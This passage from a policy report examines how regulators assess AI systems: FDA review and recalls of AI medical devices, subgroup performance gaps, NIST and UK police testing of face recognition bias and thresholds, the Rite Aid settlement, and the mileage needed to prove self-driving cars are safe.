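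Recalls offer an indirect check on whether missing evidence matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied, from authorisation to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by then.

| Does the public file report a clinical study? | Devices | Recalled |
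|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No, it states that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| It does not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw gap is threefold, but it shrinks after adjusting for other differences between the devices. A hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls occur in two sets of devices, with 1 meaning no difference. For devices whose files do not say whether there was a study, the ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. That range includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, but the researchers counted it as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. They estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a study and 4.9% if it had none, and the uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap almost completely.

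Hardware seems to matter more for recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices, and the adjusted ratio was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66). Many of these recalls had nothing to do with an algorithm. Lin and colleagues list some for misplaced lubricating grease and for a faulty locking mechanism on a scanner.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a firmer link between missing validation and recalls in a similar set of 950 devices. Products without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether a product included hardware. They also found that 43% of recall events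 came within a year of clearance, which suggests that premarket review misses problems that soon become obvious in use.

Recalls are a poor way to discover that a device works badly for one group. All tumour-detection software misses some tumours, so when it misses one in a Black patient, the hospital sees an ordinary error. The disparity shows up only when someone counts the misses separately for each group.

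### Results for separate groups

Of the 691 devices in Lin and colleagues' survey, all cleared by July 2023, only 31 (4.5%) had a public summary describing the demographics of the patients tested. Sixty (8.7%) had performance results broken down by at least one patient characteristic, most often sex, and 17 had results by race or ethnicity. Such breakdowns were available for 19% of the devices cleared since 2021, up from 2.5% of older ones.

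The tests are also small. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If a tenth of 300 patients belonged to a minority and half of those were ill, the detection rate for that minority would be based on 15 people.

Published studies of radiology products rarely report how well the products work for different groups of patients. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 products on the US or European market. Most studies described their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the number of patients in each group and the product's performance for that group. Only eight did this for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were no more likely than older ones to report results by group.

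Walston and colleagues also calculated how bad a hidden result could be. Let S be the share of all ill patients whom a product detects, and x the share of those patients who belong to a particular group. In the worst case, every missed patient comes from that group, so the lowest detection rate it could have is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) ÷ x,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Tests of one widely studied chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, found an average detection rate of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If women's share of the ill patients was the same, the product could be detecting as few as 66% of ill women. For a group that supplies 14% of the ill patients, an overall rate of 85% is compatible with detecting none of them. Nobody suspects a product of failing that completely. The point is that an overall figure hardly limits what could be happening to a small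 group.

Adding subgroup figures to existing studies would often not be enough, because many studies have too few patients. For tuberculosis software, a reliable comparison of the sexes needs an estimated 139 men and 139 women with the disease. If one person in ten has it, that means testing nearly 2,800 people. By the same calculation, 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets may be too small.

In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA asked companies to describe the patients in their training and test data, report performance for relevant subgroups, and plan for bias throughout the product's life. Comments were due by 7 April 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The agency had planned to finish it in the 2026 fiscal year if resources allowed, the trade publication MedTech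 Dive reported. It has since placed the guidance among its top priorities for the year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Even the final version will be advisory, so companies may take a different approach if it satisfies the reviewers.

### Generative AI

A tumour detector takes in one kind of image and gives one kind of answer. Generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images, can take almost any question and can answer the same question in different ways. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it should review such products. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal,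 and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a commentary by a consultant on device regulation, lists the four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. A program that tells a patient the chance of heart disease in later life would rank low on independence, while one that tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank higher on both measures. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chatbot's level can also change during a conversation, which may begin with general facts and end with instructions. Patients may be at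 greater risk than doctors because they are less able to spot a bad answer.

For premarket review, the agency is considering a competency assessment based partly on how physicians qualify. The software would first be tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases covering clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, perhaps by using records of real patients, having clinicians grade the answers, or running the software alongside normal care without letting it influence treatment. Higher-risk products might need a study that follows patients forward in time.

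Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. A person who answers questions on a small part of medicine well probably knows a good deal of the rest, and has also spent years under supervision. A model may pass the same exam and then fail at something no examiner thought to ask. Free-text answers are also hard to grade because there is no single correct answer. In September 2026 the FDA gave the company Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to develop a method in which a "jury" of language models evaluates AI-written radiology reports from a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). If those models were trained on similar data, they may overlook the same errors.

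The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for stricter monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. Monitoring matters more for these products because many will run on another company's general-purpose model, and an update to that model can change how the product behaves. The FDA would hold the maker of the finished device responsible for testing it. Developers of the underlying models could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite.

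RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. The law firms complained mainly that the paper was vague. Covington notes that the FDA does not say which generative products count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two axes relate to the three existing device classes. Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept less certainty early on in exchange for later monitoring, since it has offered something similar for other devices and been reluctant to follow through. Lenz also objects that the paper does not first address how a company should define acceptable performance when outputs vary.

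ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, supported the two axes but wanted a different standard of comparison. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) summarizes its argument that reviewers should compare a product with the care patients would realistically get without it, which in poor or rural areas may be a wait of several months or nothing at all. The argument has merit because refusing a fairly good tool can leave people with no help. But this standard would also let companies sell weaker products to the people with the worst access to doctors, who are the least likely to have someone catch an error. An agency that adopted it would need to know how the product performs for those patients.

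### Watching devices in hospitals

The system needed to monitor AI devices after sale barely exists. Companies evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. In 2025 the FDA noted that such tests are not designed to predict how devices behave in changing conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that there are no standard tools or datasets for tracking a decline in performance.

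On 3 December 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in use (ECRI, 2026). Yesil reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals into an advisory group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of their data and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款* (康, 2026).

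These hospital tests could supply evidence that premarket files lack, because they will include the hospitals' own patients and staff. However, the hospitals are volunteers. Those with data specialists and time to spare are the most likely to join, and a device may do worse in those that don't. To calculate a detection rate, someone also has to follow up patients to find out which were ill, including those the software classified as healthy. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November that buyers should ask which patients the test data represented, and mentioned that skin colour affects how well some devices work. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), which covered the speech, notes that he gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals.

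ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting faulty devices. In an ECRI survey of 124 people in charge of quality, safety and compliance, nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. Such reports can reveal a malfunction, but they have the same weakness as recalls, because the person filing one sees only a single case.

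### Approving other algorithms like drugs

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that Congress create an agency to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. A company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that it had taken adequate steps against misuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined how FDA-style oversight could apply to general-purpose AI models in *Safe before sale* (2023). AI Now, an American research institute, considered what AI regulation could borrow from the FDA in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

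Tutt first argues that the alternatives are weak. Lawsuits come after the damage, and a person harmed by an algorithm may be unable to show what went wrong or who was responsible. Drugs pose a similar problem because doctors cannot always explain how a medicine works, and a patient who gets worse cannot tell whether the medicine or the illness is to blame. Society therefore relies on experts who examine controlled tests of many patients. This reasoning applies even more strongly to discrimination, which an individual can hardly ever detect from one decision.

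Premarket approval also requires the company to produce the evidence, because it cannot sell its product until it has answered the agency's questions. In New York's dispute with UnitedHealth, by contrast, outside researchers had to find the fault, and regulators then had to press the company for a response. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to carry the burden of proof. AI Now stresses that an agency has the most leverage before a product enters the market, and that drug regulation has produced a large body of knowledge about which medicines work. Most algorithms outside medicine have no agreed definition of efficacy.

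Critics reply that a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no stated use. The same language model may draft a letter, screen job applicants and advise on a benefit claim, and no trial could cover all three. An agency could avoid this problem by approving each risky use separately, much as the FDA proposes to review the finished medical device rather than the model inside it. This would leave out harms that come from the general model itself, the Ada Lovelace Institute's main concern.

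Objections about cost and delay are harder to answer. Large firms can pay for trials and lawyers more easily than small ones, so requiring approval may protect companies already in the market. People also go without a useful product while the agency reviews it, and a model that its developer retrains every week would be out of date by the time it was approved. Tutt would limit approval to the more dangerous algorithms, and an agency can allow for retraining through change control plans. Both approaches reduce the burden, but they also mean the agency examines less.

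Another risk is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Company fees pay for a large part of the FDA's drug reviews, and its staff often move to jobs in the industry. Publishing the evidence behind each decision would let outsiders check the agency's judgement, but the thin summaries of AI devices show how little an agency may choose to publish.

The FDA reviews most medical AI without the strict testing that these proposals admire. A new drug needs substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, which usually means large randomised trials on patients. The Ada Lovelace Institute took Class III devices, the riskiest kind, as its comparison. Yet only two of the 903 AI devices in Windecker and colleagues' survey had gone through premarket approval, and 97% had needed only to match an earlier product. If Congress set up an agency for algorithms and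 copied the FDA's approach to medical software, a hiring or credit model could reach the market because it resembled one already in use, and it could repeat any unfairness in the older model.

Testing algorithms the way drugs are tested, in randomised trials, would be a much bigger step. It is possible in some fields. The US Department of Education, for example, ran a randomised trial in 73 schools of a risk score used for dropout warnings. But a trial can mislead if it measures a proxy instead of the outcome that matters, and drug regulators have made mistakes with proxies too. The FDA approved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors believed caused sudden death. In a later trial of heart attack survivors, reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

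## How government laboratories test face recognition

Government laboratories in the United States and Britain run face recognition software themselves, on photographs the developers have never seen, whereas the FDA mostly reads test results that companies send it. The task suits a laboratory because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Developers don't need a proxy like the health-care costs in Impact Pro. The main dispute is about another design choice, the threshold.

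### Scores and thresholds

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. In one-to-one verification, it compares a person with a single photograph, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. In one-to-many search, it compares an unknown face with every photograph in a database and returns the closest matches. Police use this to identify people recorded by security cameras.

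Two photographs count as a match if their score is above the threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a missed match between two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. A bank may accept annoying some customers to keep impostors out, while a detective with no other lead may want a long list of faces, even if most are wrong.

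### The American test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms as compiled software, which gives NIST black-box access. It can run the algorithms but can't see their source code or training data. NIST runs every submission on the same photographs and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Because it gets similarity scores as well as final answers, it can calculate the rates of both false matches and missed matches at any threshold.

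NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, published in December 2019, examined demographic gaps in face recognition. It covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Scientific American. The tests used more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, drawn from four collections, according to NIST. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs, NIST found the most false matches among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the fewest among Eastern Europeans. In one-to-many searches, African-American women had the highest false match rates, MIT Technology Review reported.

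Algorithms developed in Asian countries showed very little difference between Asian and White faces, which suggests that training data matters. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also lists under-representation in the training photographs as a possible cause of false matches, which occur even when the photographs being compared are excellent. Missed matches depend more on how the photographs are taken. Underexposing dark skin or failing to adjust the camera for a very tall person can cause them.

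The industry's reply was that the rates were tiny. Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for White men, and points out that this is still only one comparison in a thousand. That is a fair defence of one-to-one verification. But a search makes many comparisons, and small differences add up. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison and a search makes N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

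1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 people of the same sex, age group and region of birth as the person in the photograph. A search for someone who is not in the database returns a wrong person 3% of the time if f is 0.0003%, and 95% of the time if f is 0.03%. A user can reduce both figures by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss more correct matches. Some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST tests searches separately. NIST updated its guide to those results, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, in December 2025.

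For one-to-one verification, NIST now compares results across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. It sets each algorithm's threshold to produce three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then reports the best and worst groups. The gaps between groups remain large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* examined the system that performed best as of March 2025. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that this system's false matches were 358 times as common among women over 65 from West Africa as among men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that the absolute differences are often below one percentage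 point, and that many algorithms correctly match 98% to 99% of genuine pairs in every group.

### Britain's police database

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their software used a good algorithm. They still commissioned a test under conditions closer to their own, as Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, ran the test. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, then commissioned a similar test of the algorithm that police across the country use to search the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

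The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of a face recognition algorithm made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It put one photograph of each volunteer in a database with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It then searched for the volunteers using other pictures of them, including selfies and snapshots. To measure false matches, it removed a volunteer's photograph from the database and searched again, so that any match had to be wrong.

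With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the right person is not in the database. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last six columns give the share of searches that returned anyone when the right person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
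|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, false matches were about a hundred times as common in searches for Black women as in searches for White women. The exact ratio is uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their false match rate of 9.9% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but a gap in missed matches appeared. The software found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people.

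A false match harms a stranger in the database, who may become a suspect. That stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph, so the groups that police search for most often also supply many of the wrong candidates. The laboratory argues that how often police search for each group can matter more than bias in the algorithm. When each group was searched for equally often, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to resemble arrests, their share fell to 9%. But Black women account for about 1% of the arrests it used, so their share of the wrong candidates would still be about nine times their share of the searches. White men account for 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the wrong candidates.

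The laboratory test was also easier than police work. Its photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the police database is about a hundred times as large as the test's, so a search has far more chances to find a lookalike. Even if only 1% of the police photographs show Black women, that is 190,000 images, compared with 30,000 in the test. In Scotland, almost 98% of police searches produced no match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Many of the people sought may not have been in the database, but Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of recent custody photographs were unusable for face recognition.

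### The police choose a threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Using internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

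The complaint has some force, since a missed match can leave a rapist unidentified. But nobody knows how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost about 8% of the correct matches, whereas in police use it removed three quarters of the results. Most of those may have been the wrong people, or blurred camera images may get low scores even when the match is right, in which case the police lost real suspects. The police could have found out which by recording the outcome of each lead.

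The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to reveal the current threshold, but the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the detection rate reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the gaps in false matches were wide.

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match before anyone acts on it. The laboratory did not test those checks, which are difficult because the software returns the strangers who look most like the suspect. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database, but nobody had counted the people questioned by mistake. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists had found at least nine documented wrongful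 arrests by March 2026, most of them of Black people. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to look into the checks. The inspectorate's findings came out in November 2026, and CaraComp reports that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match and had not always logged their searches. That makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

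Other overseers complained that they had been left out. The data protection regulator said in ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Essex Police chose to pause its use of a different system, live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

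In November 2026 the government promised a law on police face recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police technologies will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and that a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that this watchdog will take over the work of several existing ones. The Home Office had expected a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm to be operational in 2026, but it will now be available to forces from 2027.

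The Home Office calls the new algorithm unbiased, but in an earlier summary it said only that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation". A force that picks a different setting may get a different result. "Significant" is meant statistically, so the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups could be due to chance. Even the old algorithm passes that test for false matches at a threshold of 0.85, where it wrongly matched 1.2% of Black women and no White people. With 401 volunteers, a real gap of that size is hard to detect. A law that requires independent testing would need to specify how many people the test must include and oblige forces to use the threshold at which the software passed.

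### Rite Aid's shops

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with the company. The FTC based its case on how Rite Aid had used the system, including thousands of false alerts that its employees had recorded. The commission had not tested the software in a laboratory.

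Rite Aid had built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality. Some came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, according to the FTC. The FTC alleged that the company regularly ignored its own image standards and that its training hardly mentioned false matches. Commissioner Bedoya added that the company had told staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Each extra face in a database is another chance of a false match, so while the rates are low, ten times as many faces produce roughly ten times as many false alerts with the same algorithm and threshold.

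The alerts usually didn't show staff how confident the system was. For most people in the database, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant approaching the person, asking them to leave, and calling the police if they refused, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. The system sometimes matched customers with people enrolled thousands of miles away. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

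EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, by a privacy group, notes that Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where White people were not the largest group. FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) alleges that false matches were also more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Because this allegation compares shops, it doesn't show whether the algorithm or bad photographs caused the extra false matches. An engineer would need to know the cause to fix the system.

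The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The commission also faulted the company for never asking its two suppliers whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. A good NIST result would have been evidence of such testing, but it would not have covered blurry enrolment photographs or what staff did after an alert.

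### Whether public rankings improved the products

Face recognition has improved enormously while NIST has been publishing results. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. One would have accepted the pair only at a threshold so low that 48% of comparisons between different people also counted as matches. For two algorithms from 2024 and 2025, the equivalent figure is less than one in two million. But over the same period developers adopted deep neural networks, a far more powerful method, and they would surely have done so without NIST. We can't tell how much the rankings added, because there is no comparable industry without a public test.

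There is better evidence that companies care about their ranking. Paravision's *A Critical Choice*, a piece of marketing material, uses NIST's demographic figures to compare the 25 suppliers with the fewest missed matches by the false match rate for each one's worst-served group. Paravision's rate is the lowest, the next supplier's is more than five times as high, and the highest is more than 24 times as high. Products with similar rates of missed matches can therefore have very different false match rates for the group they serve worst, and buyers can see this only because NIST publishes both figures.

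So far the competition seems to have improved overall accuracy more than equality. For all 24 of Paravision's rivals, the worst-served group is West African women aged 65 and over. In 2019 the gaps between groups often reached a factor of 100 or more, and in 2025 one leading system had a gap of a factor of 358. These figures come from different comparisons, so they don't prove that the gaps have grown, but they give no sign that the gaps have closed. Accuracy and equality need not conflict, since NIST found in 2019 that the search algorithms with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate.

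A ranking is also useful only if buyers act on it. The Home Office upgraded the Police National Database's algorithm in 2021, two years after NIST had shown that many search algorithms produced the most false matches for Black women. Wilding and Boffey report that the ministry's own tests in 2022 found more false matches among women than men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office cites the replacement algorithm as part of its response to the laboratory's test. But contracts for that test were agreed only in March 2024, according to Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, and police will still be using the old algorithm at the start of 2027.

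## How road-safety agencies judge self-driving cars

NIST can rank face recognition algorithms because it gives every developer the same photographs and knows the right answers. Driving has no equivalent set of right answers, and no federal agency in the United States gives a self-driving car a driving test before it carries passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, mostly judges these cars by what happens on the road. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest record. It runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

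### Self-certification and approval

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their own products meet them. NHTSA buys and tests some models, but companies don't need its permission to start selling. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well a car must drive itself in traffic. NHTSA regulates that through its power over defects. A manufacturer must recall and repair any vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the vehicle meets every standard. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update to cars the company still owns, whereas recalls of AI medical devices often concern hardware.

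In the European Union, self-driving cars must be approved before they can be sold. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a national authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads. The regulation suggests a target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, or about a third of the American rate.

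In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to get government authorisation before use. Its safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), mostly engineers at Waymo, tried to solve this problem in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* by simulating a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

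California combines self-certification with permits. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them. The DMV relies heavily on the company's own evidence when it issues a permit, but it can restrict or suspend the permit later.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose human drivers are involved in r deaths per mile, and a driverless fleet covers m miles. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as people, its chance of getting through those miles without a death would be e^(−rm). A clean record is good evidence that the fleet is safer only if that chance is small. Statisticians usually ask for 5% or less, which they call 95% confidence. Solving e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives

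m = −ln(0.05) ÷ r.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, using the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A death during testing increases the number of miles the fleet must drive, but it doesn't prove that the fleet is dangerous. The chance of at most one death is e^(−rm) × (1 + rm), which falls to 5% when rm reaches 4.74. The same method gives the figures for further deaths.

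| Deaths on the fleet's record | Miles needed for 95% confidence that it beats the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers will have many deaths before there is enough data to show that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles of driving.

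Agencies can test a fleet's injury rate much sooner than its death rate because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But injuries are then a proxy for deaths, and a car that brakes gently and rarely gets into minor collisions could still fail in the rare, fast situations that kill people.

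### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo says its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is slightly less than it would need if its record included no deaths, but the record includes one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was not at fault, but its comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With this death counted, it would need at least 435 million miles.

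Waymo's record on injuries is much stronger. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Dividing each number of crashes avoided by the matching percentage reduction gives the approximate number Waymo expected from human drivers.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
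|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 58 | 3 |

Chance could plausibly move the count of 185 injury crashes by about 27 either way, which would put the reduction in injury crashes between 79% and 85%. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction in serious crashes could be from about 85% to 99%. Neither range comes close to zero. The human benchmark, the number of crashes that people would have had, is a larger source of uncertainty.

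*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, explains how to build a human benchmark. The benchmark is the number of crashes in police reports divided by state estimates of how far people drove, using only the types of vehicle, road and place that match Waymo's service. Data on Waymo's crashes comes from its reports to NHTSA, and its mileage comes from the company.

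Several choices in the comparison with human drivers affect the result. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, an 82% reduction would be about 74%. Some streets are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo (2025) publishes a "dynamic benchmark" that gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. The files for that benchmark compare Waymo's driving up to June 2025 with human crashes from 2022. If human driving became safer after 2022, the comparison would overstate Waymo's safety advantage. Waymo's June 2026 update (Waymo, 2026) describes a comparison with human drivers over the same period.

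An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the main finding. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, so a regulator in a new city can't assume it will match the average. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco.

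Pooling the miles also assumes that the driver stays the same, but Waymo keeps updating its software. The fleet covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly four million a week. At that pace, a new version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then. A bad version can also go unnoticed in the total. In autumn 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. If a faulty release had doubled the rate of injury crashes for eight weeks, it would have added about 11 crashes to the 185, well within the range of chance variation.

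### What companies have to report

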